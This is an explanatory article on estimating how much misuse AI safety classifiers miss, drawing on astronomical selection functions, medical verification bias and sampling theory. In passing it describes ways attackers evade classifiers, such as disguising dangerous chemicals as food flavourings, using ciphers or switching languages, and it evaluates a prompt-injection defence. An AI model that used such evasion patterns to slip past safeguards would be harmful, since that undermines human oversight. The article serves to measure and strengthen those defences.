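# Measuring how well AI misuse classifiers detect misuse across different kinds of input

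## What does detection mean for a misuse classifier?

A misuse classifier is a model or rule that scores an input, an output or a conversation for harmful use and flags it when the score passes a threshold. AI developers use these classifiers to catch people who want a chatbot's help with weapons, malware or fraud, and online platforms run similar ones on posts and images. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models, the most capable systems in use. A classifier's performance is hard to measure because the harmful conversations that no classifier flagged sit unmarked among the harmless ones in the developer's logs, so nobody can simply count the misses. Evaluators have to estimate them, and to do that they first have to decide what counts as a detection.

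### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can examine a request at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document for an image generator, describes a fairly full set of these points. A text classifier examines the request before generation starts. A second model then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

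For text, the prompt and the answer may make sense only together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it. Attackers had got models to rename dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, and an answer in that code looks harmless without the prompt.

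Other checks run later and use more context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers a model with strong hacking abilities, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection after the fact, with monitoring that covers a wider context for high-risk users. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, filters block the response to a suspicious request, which triggers an automated review. Human reviewers step in when needed, and the company may suspend the account. People use the word "detection" both for a live block, which prevents the answer, and for a flag the next day, which can at best stop the user from coming back.

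### What a threshold does

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless traffic. Developers often choose the threshold by how much harmless traffic it flags, because they have a lot of harmless traffic to test on. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Choosing a threshold this way doesn't involve counting misuse, so it doesn't show what share of misuse the classifier catches.

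The final system has two stages. The first is a classifier that uses very little compute. It checks every exchange using the protected model's internal activations and escalates suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. In a month-long shadow run on production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage checks only escalated exchanges, so the system can't catch any misuse that the first stage misses.

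A classifier that ranks inputs well may also detect misuse poorly at a given threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that a classifier whose scores do not match real event rates may rank attacks correctly on average but still score many of them below the strict threshold needed to keep false alarms low.

### Four counts and four measures

Once the threshold is fixed, every case falls into one of four cells.

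| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True misuse | caught (TP) | missed (FN) |
| Harmless | false alarm (FP) | passed (TN) |

The letters stand for true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative. Four ratios follow from them:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true misuse cases that the classifier flags. Astronomers, who face the same problem with faint stars, call it completeness.
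- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are true misuse.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (all cases), the share of all cases that are true misuse.

Papers use different names for these measures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, uses a missed-attack rate (one minus recall) and a benign pass rate (one minus the false-positive rate).

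The worked examples from here on use an invented chat service that handles 1,000,000 conversations, 800,000 in English and 200,000 in other languages. Prevalence is 0.2% in both groups, which gives 1,600 misuse cases in English and 400 in other languages. The classifier scores each conversation, and a score above the threshold counts as a detection. Its recall is 90% in English and 50% in other languages, and its false-positive rate is 1% in both.

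| | Misuse cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,600 | 1,440 | 160 | 7,984 | 9,424 |
| Other languages | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1,996 | 2,196 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,640 | 360 | 9,980 | 11,620 |

Overall recall is 1,640 / 2,000, or 82%. This is close to the recall for English because English makes up four fifths of the misuse. The overall figure doesn't show that the other languages, with only one fifth of the misuse, account for more than half of the misses (200 out of 360).

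Precision is 1,640 / 11,620, or about 14%. That looks terrible for a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but there are 998,000 harmless conversations for it to be wrong about. With prevalence written as π, recall as R and the false-positive rate as F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At π = 0.002, R = 0.82 and F = 0.01, the formula gives a precision of 14%. On a test set that is half misuse, the same recall and false-positive rate would give nearly 99%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting signs of mental distress to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that caught every sick person and wrongly flagged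 1% of healthy people would flag about a hundred healthy people for each sick one.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly useless here. The invented classifier gets 989,660 of the million conversations right, or 98.97%. A classifier that never flags anything would detect no misuse, yet it would get 998,000 right, or 99.8%.

The flag rate is more informative than it looks, provided that one has some idea of prevalence. A classifier cannot catch more cases than it flags, so recall can be no higher than the flag rate divided by prevalence. If the invented service tightened its threshold until it flagged only 0.05% of conversations, it would have 500 flags for 2,000 misuse cases, and recall could not exceed 25% even if every flag were correct. (This is no criticism of Anthropic's system, which has the same flag rate but a narrower target, chemical, biological,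 radiological and nuclear weapons. Misuse of that kind may well be far rarer than 0.2%.)

### Why the flagged pile gives precision and not recall

Precision depends only on flagged cases, so the service can estimate it by having experts read all 11,620 flags, or a random few hundred, and calculating the share that are true misuse. The reading takes time, and the experts will sometimes err.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting had disabled both blocking and logging for some of Anthropic's traffic. After discovering this, Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning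 misuse. This is good evidence about how often the flags were right, but reading those 62 transcripts could not show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed.

Recall depends on how many misuse cases the classifier missed, and those cases are among the unflagged conversations. Suppose that the 988,380 unflagged conversations on the invented service held 14,760 misuse cases instead of 360. Recall would then be 1,640 out of 16,400, or 10%. The flagged pile would still hold 11,620 conversations, 1,640 of them misuse, for a precision of 14%, so studying it could not show whether the classifier catches four in five misuse cases or one in ten. The false-positive rate would rise only from 1.00% to 1.01%, because harmless traffic far outnumbers misuse in both cases. For practical purposes, a team that reads only flagged conversations can estimate precision and the false-positive rate. Estimating recall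 requires evidence from outside the flagged pile, most directly a sample of the unflagged conversations.

### What counts as one detection

The discussion so far has assumed agreement on what to count, including whether to count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users is about seven times higher because one user sends many messages, and only a few need to show signs for that user to be counted.

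Recall also depends on whether we count conversations or accounts. Suppose that the 400 misuse conversations in other languages come from 100 accounts, four each, and that an account counts as detected once the classifier flags any of its misuse conversations. If the classifier catches each conversation with probability 50%, independently of the others, it misses all four with probability 0.5⁴, about 6%, and recall by account is 94%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a user who writes in the same language about the same topic each time probably evades the classifier for the same reason each time. If the classifier catches either all four of an account's conversations or none, recall by account falls back to 50%. Counting by account also makes false flags more likely for harmless users. At a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, someone with 100 harmless conversations has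 a 63% chance of at least one false flag, again assuming independence.

The timing of a flag also matters, because a flag near the end of a long answer comes after the model has written most of the text. In a test on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

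When a system has several layers of classifiers, the reported detection rate depends on the layer and the denominator. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The company also reports "safe output" of 99.1%, which is the share of all 3,112 images that either broke no rule or would have been blocked. The first three figures measure recall, the share of violations caught, but safe output also improves when the generator produces fewer violating images, whatever the classifiers do. In the generator's "thinking" mode, combined recall was lower, at 87.5%, yet safe output was slightly higher, at 99.2%, because only 6.7% of the generated images were violations, compared with 22.0% in the other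 mode. The safe-output figures alone would not show that the classifiers caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode.

### When the outcome is "review"

Many systems do more than flag an input or let it pass. OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-Live*, a voice model, lists steering the response, interrupting it, playing a spoken safety message, offering support resources in text and ending the call. An evaluator has to decide which of these actions count as detections before computing recall.

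In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much that decision can affect the results for their own system. Prompt injection means planting hostile instructions in text that a language model will read, and the Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting such models to outside tools. Their defence allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a human for review. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign, and examined the stored decision for each. The main configuration allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred 3,424.

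For the same decisions on the same texts, recall is 94.77% and the false-positive rate 11.70% if a referral counts as a detection, but 0.80% and 1.51% if only a block counts. Each pair has one figure that looks respectable, so a careless or motivated author could quote the recall from the first convention beside the false-positive rate from the second. Neither pair shows that 68.5% of all traffic went to a human, which is probably what matters most to an operator. At that rate, the invented service would need people to read 685,000 conversations.

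The two authors then switched on a language model to help with the doubtful cases.

| Configuration | Recall / false-positive rate, referrals count | Recall / false-positive rate, only blocks count | Referred to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without model review | 94.77% / 11.70% | 0.80% / 1.51% | 68.5% |
| With model review | 94.77% / 11.70% | 42.28% / 4.73% | 38.6% |

The model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them on malicious texts, and under the convention that counts referrals this changed nothing whatever.

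Even the 1.51% reflects a misplaced word list and has little to do with how well the defence recognises attacks. All 23 benign texts behind it were caught by a filter meant for the model's outputs, which the system had been running on the first 100 characters of each input. The filter reacted mostly to words such as "password", and one of the texts it caught was a question about resetting a forgotten one. The system was also tuned and tested on the same collection of texts, so none of these rates predicts how it would perform on live traffic. That does not affect the gap between the conventions, which comes from how cases are counted. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of cases in each final state, the referral rate and the precision of the blocks beside the usual measures, which is easy for anyone who kept the records.

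The policy also has to be fixed, because whether a request is misuse depends on the rules. If a classifier's policy covers only weapons requests, passing a phishing email is not a miss. Rules can also differ between users of one service. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. The two auditors read eight of their system's false positives, drawn at random from those that a simpler rule-based filter had let through. Four were plainly ordinary requests, including one about repairing a cracked pipe, but another asked for sexually explicit fiction. The flag on that request counts as an error because the collection labels it benign for containing no injection, though it would be a correct detection on a service that forbids such fiction.

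## How does detection depend on the attributes of an input?

Recall on the invented service is 90% in English and 50% in other languages, and each of those figures is probably itself an average over short and long conversations, plain and disguised requests, and different topics. Astronomers have a name for a detection rate that varies like this. They call it a selection function. For a misuse classifier, the selection function S(q) is the probability that the classifier flags a true misuse case with attributes q, where q might be the language, length, format, topic or number of turns. On average,

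observed(q) = true(q) × S(q)

where true(q) is the number of misuse cases with those attributes and observed(q) is the number that the classifier catches. S(q) lies between 0 and 1, and it is simply recall for one kind of case.

No AI study seems to use the term in this sense, so applying it to misuse classifiers is an analogy. But AI researchers measure the same quantity when they report recall for separate groups of inputs. Astronomers have worked out more about how to use it, and AI researchers can learn from their mistakes.

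### Malmquist bias

In 1922 the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist described a bias, now known as Malmquist bias, in surveys that detect only stars above a certain apparent brightness. Such surveys find luminous stars out to great distances but dim ones only nearby, so luminous stars are overrepresented in the catalogue and the average luminosity comes out too high. The effect can be very large. A star ten times as luminous as another is visible about three times as far away, and so across a volume about 30 times as large. If the two kinds were equally common in space, the catalogue would contain about 30 luminous stars for every dim one.

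In *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling*, Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021) analysed a real catalogue of about 100,000 white dwarfs, the small, dim remnants of burnt-out stars. The number of white dwarfs in the catalogue peaked near an absolute magnitude of 11 (a higher magnitude means a dimmer star). Once the researchers allowed for the volume in which the survey could have seen each kind of white dwarf, the peak moved to about magnitude 15, some 40 times dimmer.

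Classifiers probably catch blatant requests more often than subtle ones, so a team that studies only the caught cases would think that misuse is more blatant than it is. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slurs or profanity. The language model OLMo-2-7B let it through, while another, Gemma-2-9B, flagged it. Two purpose-built safety classifiers in the study, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, but those overall rates don't show which kinds of item they missed.

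### How astronomers measured what Gaia misses

Gaia, a European space telescope that began observing in 2014, has catalogued well over a billion stars. That is only about 1% of the stars in the Milky Way, according to Hunt and Vasiliev (2025), in *Milky Way dynamics in light of Gaia*. Most of the others are too faint for Gaia to detect, but it also misses some that are bright enough. A star enters the catalogue only after at least five usable detections. Gaia scans some parts of the sky less often than others, and in very crowded regions its onboard system prioritizes bright stars. A star's chance of being catalogued therefore depends on both its brightness and its position.

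The simplest way to measure a star survey's selection function is to take a more complete catalogue and count what share of its stars the survey missed. Boubert and Everall (2020), in *Completeness of the Gaia-verse II*, point out that there is no more complete catalogue to check Gaia against. Developers likewise have no full list of the misuse in their traffic to check a classifier against.

*An empirical model of the Gaia DR3 selection function* (Cantat-Gaudin, Fouesneau and colleagues, 2022) got around this problem by using DECaPS, a ground-based survey that detects fainter stars than Gaia and covers about 7% of the sky. The team divided the overlap between the surveys into 2,906 regions and calculated the share of DECaPS stars at each brightness that Gaia had also recorded. To extend the result to the other 93% of the sky, they needed a predictor that they could calculate from Gaia's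 own data.

Crowding causes Gaia to miss stars, but the number of Gaia stars in a region was a poor predictor of these misses because the count leaves out the missed stars. Two regions with the same number of Gaia stars could differ by a factor of four in their DECaPS star counts. A better predictor was M₁₀, the median magnitude of the catalogued stars in a region that have ten or fewer usable detections. These stars barely made it into the catalogue, so if they are fairly bright, detection is difficult in that region and Gaia has probably missed most of the fainter stars.

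With this single predictor, the model was accurate to within a few per cent across the sky. It was also tested on Hubble images of 26 globular clusters, many of them more crowded than anything in the calibration data. The only noticeable error was in the core of the densest cluster, Omega Centauri, where the model was off by 20%. For a misuse classifier, the nearest counterpart to M₁₀ might be the caught cases that score just above the threshold, but whether they predict recall would need to be tested.

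*Forward model of the Gaia DR3 selection function* (Castro-Ginard, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many stars are missing from the Gaia catalogue without using an outside survey. A forward model simulates the process that produced the data, which here is how a star gets into the catalogue. Each star crosses Gaia's view n times and Gaia detects it k times, and the catalogue lists k for every star with at least five detections. The chance of detection per crossing can be estimated from the spread of k among the listed stars, and then used to calculate how many stars fell short of five. For example, a star with a 30% chance per crossing and 25 crossings has about a 90% chance of reaching five detections, so roughly one such star is missing for every nine in the catalogue.

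n is hard to determine because Gaia's planned schedule differs from the scans it actually made. Boubert and Everall reconstructed the schedule partly from the detections themselves, which pulled n towards k and made Gaia look more efficient than it was. An updated version of their model estimated that the catalogue was nearly 100% complete at magnitude 21 across most of the sky, but the comparison with DECaPS showed only 60–80% for most of the Galactic plane. Castro-Ginard and colleagues treated n as unknown and estimated it together with the detection rate. Their results were close to those of the 2022 model down to magnitude 21, but at fainter magnitudes their completeness curve rises again, which makes no physical sense. They traced the rise to galaxies that Gaia's software had recorded as fainter than they are, and advise against using the model beyond magnitude 21.

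This second approach depends on many separate chances to detect the same star. A classifier usually scores a conversation once, and running it again on the same text will normally give the same score. Developers are therefore mostly left with the 2022 approach, which is to find reference labels for some of the misuse, measure S there, and extend it with care to the rest. (A stronger detector can sometimes take the place of the deeper survey.)

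### Weighting caught misuse by 1/S

On the invented service, other languages account for 20% of all misuse but only 12% of caught misuse (200 cases out of 1,640). A team that knew S could undo this distortion by counting each caught case as 1/S cases:

- English: 1,440 / 0.90 = 1,600
- Other languages: 200 / 0.50 = 400

Each caught case in another language represents itself and one case that the classifier missed. Design weights in survey sampling work the same way, but survey researchers set the chance of selection and so know it exactly. The team has to measure S separately, and it has to remove the 9,980 false alarms from the flagged inputs before weighting the rest.

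The method breaks down where S is close to zero. Suppose that 50 of the 400 misuse conversations in other languages are in a cipher, and that the classifier catches each of these with probability 2%, so each caught case has a weight of 50. Over many similar batches of traffic, the team would catch no ciphered cases about 36% of the time and estimate zero. It would catch exactly one about 37% of the time and correctly estimate 50. The rest of the time it would catch two or more and estimate at least 100. These estimates average 50, but any single one is nearly useless. If S is exactly zero, the classifier never catches a case to weight, however much misuse there is. *No Evidence for More Earth-sized Planets in the Habitable Zone* (2023), which counts planets around other stars, similarly notes that weighting can constrain how common planets are only where astronomers have detected some.

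Rix and colleagues start from an assumed true population, multiply it by S, and compare the result with the survey's observations, which avoids dividing by a small S. Khanna, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GaiaUnlimited*, used this method to fit a model of the Milky Way's disc to about ten million giant stars. Suppose the classifier caught none of the ciphered conversations. If S is 2%, any true number up to 148 would leave at least a 5% chance of catching none, so the team could report "probably fewer than 150", whereas weighting would have given zero. The upper limit is much less misleading than zero, but calculating it still requires a decent estimate of S, and at S = 0 there is no upper limit.

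Errors in S also distort the estimate more when S is small. The table shows the estimate for a group of 400 true cases when the team's figure for S is five percentage points too low or too high.

| True S | Caught | Estimate if S is 5 points too low | Estimate if S is 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 360 | 424 | 379 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 444 | 364 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 800 | 267 |

An error that hardly matters at 90% recall doubles the estimate at 10%.

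Even when S is known perfectly, estimates will be wrong if the attributes are wrong. *Improving the Accuracy of Planet Occurrence Rates from Kepler* (Hsu, Ford and colleagues, 2018) simulated planet surveys with a true rate of 0.05 planets per star, for planets near the limit of detection. Weighting by 1/S consistently gave too low a rate, because the weights used each planet's measured size, which contains errors, while the chance of detection depends on its true size. The invented service would have a similar problem if language-detection software labelled half of the 200 caught non-English cases as English. The team would then estimate 1,711 misuse cases in English and 200 in other languages, which is half the true number for other languages.

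### Estimating S from labelled cases

The team first has to choose which attributes to include in q. Rix and colleagues recommend the smallest set that causes inclusion or exclusion, as long as the model of the population can predict those attributes. Cantat-Gaudin and colleagues found no sign that a star's colour affects its chance of entering the Gaia catalogue once its brightness and position are fixed. Red stars tend to be fainter, so a simple comparison of colours would still have shown a gap. Leaving out an attribute that matters makes the weights wrong. If q contains only language, a caught conversation in cipher gets a weight of 2 when it should get 50. The total for other languages may still be right, but misuse in cipher will look much rarer than it is.

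With the attributes chosen, the simplest estimate comes from sorting labelled misuse cases into bins and counting. Castro-Ginard, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the selection function of Gaia DR3 sub-samples*, set out the standard calculation. If every value of S between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, then after catching k cases out of n the plausible values follow a beta distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with

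mean = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = (k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

Suppose a bin holds ten labelled misuse cases and the classifier catches nine. The distribution for its detection rate in that bin is Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 10/12, or 83%, and a central 95% interval from 59% to 98%. The classifier might therefore miss as few as one case in fifty or as many as two in five. If it caught 90 cases out of 100, the interval would narrow from 39 percentage points to about 12.

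AI papers often use the Wilson interval, another formula that works well with small counts. For a result of nine out of ten, it gives nearly the same range, 60% to 98%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports that the service's fraud detector had a recall of 84.9% on a set of 234 English cases, both harmful and harmless, with a Wilson interval of 77.4% to 90.2%.

The mean can be misleading in small bins, especially when recall is low. If the true S is 5% and a bin holds three cases, the classifier will most likely catch none of them, and the formula gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. For an empty bin it gives 50%, which reflects only the starting assumption. Castro-Ginard and colleagues found that bins of about 20 stars limit the bias to around 5% when the true probability is at least one half, and they recommend larger bins for lower probabilities.

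Ten languages, three lengths, four formats and five topics would make 600 bins, so even 2,000 labelled misuse cases would leave only about three in each. Logistic regression needs fewer cases because it assumes that the logarithm of the odds, S / (1 − S), is a sum of effects, one for each attribute. In this example, it requires 19 coefficients instead of 600 separate estimates.

Attributes may combine in ways that adding up their separate effects would miss. Suppose a fifth of the misuse conversations in each language group of the invented service are long, and recall is as follows.

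| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Other languages | 60% | 10% | 50% |

In English, length multiplies the odds of a catch by about 0.4. If it had the same effect in other languages, recall for long conversations there would be 37%. It is actually 10%, so the regression needs an interaction term, an extra effect that applies only when both attributes are present:

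log(S / (1 − S)) = 2.44 − 2.04·other − 0.93·long − 1.68·other·long

Here "other" and "long" are 1 when the attribute is present and 0 otherwise. With four cells, the model has as many coefficients as cells. It needs fewer coefficients than cells when there are many attributes and only a few well-chosen interactions.

The 2022 Gaia model takes a similar approach, describing S as an S-shaped curve that falls as stars get fainter. M₁₀ sets where the curve drops and how steeply, so the effect of brightness depends on the region. Ten coefficients replaced three separate parameters for each of the 2,906 regions. Cantat-Gaudin and colleagues considered letting a machine-learning system choose the predictors, but expected it to pick up correlations that held only in the 7% of the sky with reference data. A developer who measures S on a few thousand labelled cases and applies it to millions of conversations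 runs the same risk.

Partial pooling helps when some cells have few cases. It estimates each cell from its own cases but pulls the result towards the average of similar cells, more strongly when the cell has fewer cases. One version replaces the flat starting assumption with a beta distribution fitted to the other cells. Suppose that recall across many languages averages 50%, and that the spread between languages justifies a starting weight equal to ten cases, five caught and five missed. The estimate for a language with k of n cases caught is then (k + 5) / (n + 10).

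| Language | Caught / labelled | Raw recall | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 2 | 100% | 58% |
| B | 10 / 100 | 10% | 14% |
| C | 0 / 3 | 0% | 38% |

The results look sensible for A and B, but may not be for language C. If C's true recall is 5%, pooling has replaced a nearly correct figure with one that is far too high, and the 95% range of 15% to 65% doesn't include the true value. Pooling assumes that a cell resembles its neighbours, which may not hold for a language that the classifier never learned. It makes sense to use the pooled figure for C provisionally and to label more cases in C first.

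Astronomers pool data in several ways. *A selection function toolbox for subsets of astronomical catalogues* (2021) presents software that smooths S across position, brightness and colour, assuming that neighbouring values are related. The brightest stars are too few to estimate S precisely, so Castro-Ginard and colleagues (2026) suggest using larger bins or linking neighbouring ones. One smoothing method took about a week on 88 processor cores, while simple counting took tens of minutes. On a test case, the two gave similar maps, though the one from counting was noisier.

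### When several stages have to agree

A case may have to pass several stages before it counts as detected. Suppose a first classifier escalates 95% of misuse, a second flags 90% of what the first escalated, and human reviewers confirm 80% of what the second flagged. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, which is lower than the recall of any single stage.

Multiplying the rates works only because each one is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. In the formula used by Castro-Ginard and colleagues (2023), the second factor is likewise the probability that a star is selected, given that it is already in the parent catalogue. Suppose the team had instead tested the second classifier on all 1,000 cases. The 50 that the first classifier missed are probably hard, and if the second caught only five of them, its recall would be 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. The product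 would be 65%, which is too low. If the team had tested the second classifier on a benchmark of blatant requests and measured 98% recall, the product would be 74%, which is too high.

Reviewers count as a stage because they discard some real misuse along with the false alarms. Rix and colleagues faced a similar problem in a search for white dwarfs, which first returned 737,899 candidates. A quality filter removed 83% of them as faulty measurements, close to the 86% of the invented service's flags that are false alarms. To estimate how many real white dwarfs the filter removed, they ran it on ones that other observations had already confirmed. It removed no more than about 5% of those brighter than magnitude 19.5. A developer can likewise estimate how much real misuse reviewers discard by slipping confirmed cases into their queue.

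When two checks work side by side and a flag from either is enough, the share of cases that both miss equals the product of their individual miss rates only if they miss cases independently. If OpenAI's prompt and image checks had missed images independently, together they would have missed 2.9% of the violating images in its test (22.8% × 12.7%). They actually missed 3.9%, which suggests that some images were hard for both.

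### Where the analogy breaks down

Astronomers can work with a low S if they know its value. Rix and colleagues point out that a random two thirds of the Gaia catalogue would give the same scientific results as the whole, if the analysis accounted for the missing third. A developer could estimate the amount of misuse equally well from a classifier with a known recall of two thirds, but a third of the harmful requests would still get through.

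People who want a chatbot's help with malware will switch to whatever language or format gets past the classifier, so a measured S(q) for a misuse classifier can go out of date. Gaia's S(q) doesn't go out of date in this way, because stars don't change in response to what Gaia misses.

Misuse is a judgement, and experts can disagree about it even under one fixed policy, whereas astronomers can usually settle whether a star exists by taking a deeper image. Suppose that experts label 100 cases as misuse and the classifier catches 50 of them. A second panel reads the same policy more strictly and adds 25 borderline cases, of which the classifier had caught five. Recall falls from 50% to 44%, though neither the classifier nor the traffic has changed.

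## How can misses be counted from a sample of real traffic?

Most developers have confirmed misuse cases on file, from user reports, investigations that ended in a ban, and cases they published. The share of these cases that a classifier flags is likely to be higher than its recall across all misuse. Each case is on file because a person or a system noticed it, and misuse that is easy to notice is probably also easier for a classifier to catch.

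Published cases are the most heavily selected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel found so far. One case involves a Russian-linked espionage group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A classifier's recall on such groups is worth knowing, but it could be much higher or lower than its recall on everyday fraud.

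Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts are useful for studying how attackers who get caught behave, but using them to measure recall would be circular. If, hypothetically, the classifier's flags had led to 800 of the bans, its recall on these accounts would be at least 96%, however many other malicious accounts had gone undetected.

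User reports work somewhat better on social platforms than on chatbots, because people other than the offender see a post. Usually only one person sees a chatbot conversation, and someone who is getting help with malware has no reason to report it.

### Verification bias

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but few people have one after a normal scan. Verification bias is the error that arises when mainly flagged cases receive reference labels.

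Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, 75 of whom have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the abnormal group have a biopsy and only a tenth of the normal group do, so the five missed cancers represent about 50 in the whole normal group.

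Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction, which scales each group up to its full size. For a misuse classifier it reads:

caught = flagged cases × (misuse found among labelled flagged cases / labelled flagged cases)

missed = unflagged cases × (misuse found among labelled unflagged cases / labelled unflagged cases)

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

In the example, the scan caught an estimated 67 cancers and missed 50, so its recall is 57%. Medical researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review in which 54% of 112 studies from major journals had this bias, and another in which 26% of 145 studies had it without their authors noticing.

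The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy are no more or less likely to have cancer than those who didn't. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction uses his result alone to estimate how many of the other 220 had cancer, so if his biopsy had found cancer, the correction would have counted all of them as having it. Day and colleagues repeat others' advice to biopsy a random share of the people who test negative.

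The invented service, whose true recall is 82%, shows how badly the correction can fail without a random share. Suppose experts read all 11,620 flags and also 200 unflagged conversations that users reported, 40 of which are real misuse. Without a correction, recall appears to be 1,640 out of 1,680, or 98%. The correction applies the one-fifth misuse rate among the reported conversations to all 988,380 unflagged conversations, which gives 197,676 misses and a recall below 1%.

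### Drawing the sample at random

Reading a random biopsy-sized share of conversations is much easier to justify than performing random biopsies. The team needs a probability sample, in which every unflagged conversation has a known, non-zero chance of being drawn. Each sampled conversation then has a design weight, one divided by that chance, which is the number of conversations it stands for. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds up the design weights of the misuse cases in the sample:

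estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of drawing conversation i, and yᵢ is 1 if the experts label it misuse and 0 otherwise. A missed case with a 1% chance of being drawn adds 100 to the total one time in a hundred and nothing the rest of the time, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the chances differ widely, as long as none is zero and the experts label correctly. The Begg and Greenes correction gives the same answer when the labelled cases in each group are a random sample of that group.

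If the invented service draws 5,000 of its 988,380 unflagged conversations at random, each stands for about 198. There are 360 misses in the whole pile, so the sample will contain 1.8 of them on average, and about 16% of the time it will contain none. With p now standing for the share of misuse in the pile, N for the size of the pile and n for the size of the sample, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is

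N × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 988,380 × √(0.000364 / 5,000) ≈ 267

An estimate of 360 with a standard error of 267 is close to useless. One conversation more or less changes it by 198.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their own example. Finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies in the normal group would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also looked at published studies. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% after finding no misses, and a single miss would have cut it to 70%. The estimate was much steadier in a heart disease study that found 32 misses. Recall there was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. The uncertainty in the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the labellers find, and even a large study can find very few.

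### Using a second score to find more misses

The team can find more misses with the same number of labels if it can estimate which conversations are more likely to be misses. Suppose a stronger model gives every unflagged conversation a second score, and the top 1% by this score (9,884 conversations) contains 288 of the 360 misses. The remaining 978,496 conversations contain the other 72. The team can treat the two groups as strata and sample each at its own rate.

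The variance of the estimate is the sum of Nₕ²σₕ² / nₕ over the strata, where Nₕ is the size of a stratum, nₕ is the number of labels it gets, and σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) is the standard deviation within the stratum. Neyman allocation minimizes this sum by giving each stratum labels in proportion to Nₕσₕ.

| Design | Labels in top 1% | Labels in remainder | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
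| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 4,950 | 267 |
| Equal split | 2,500 | 2,500 | 171 |
| Neyman allocation | 827 | 4,173 | 142 |

Neyman allocation assigns five sixths of the labels to the remainder, even though it has only a fifth of the misses, because the remainder is 99 times as large as the top 1%. Its Nₕσₕ is about 8,390, against 1,660 for the top 1%. If the labels were split equally, each miss found in the remainder would add 391 to the estimate, compared with only four for each miss found in the top 1%, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the remainder.

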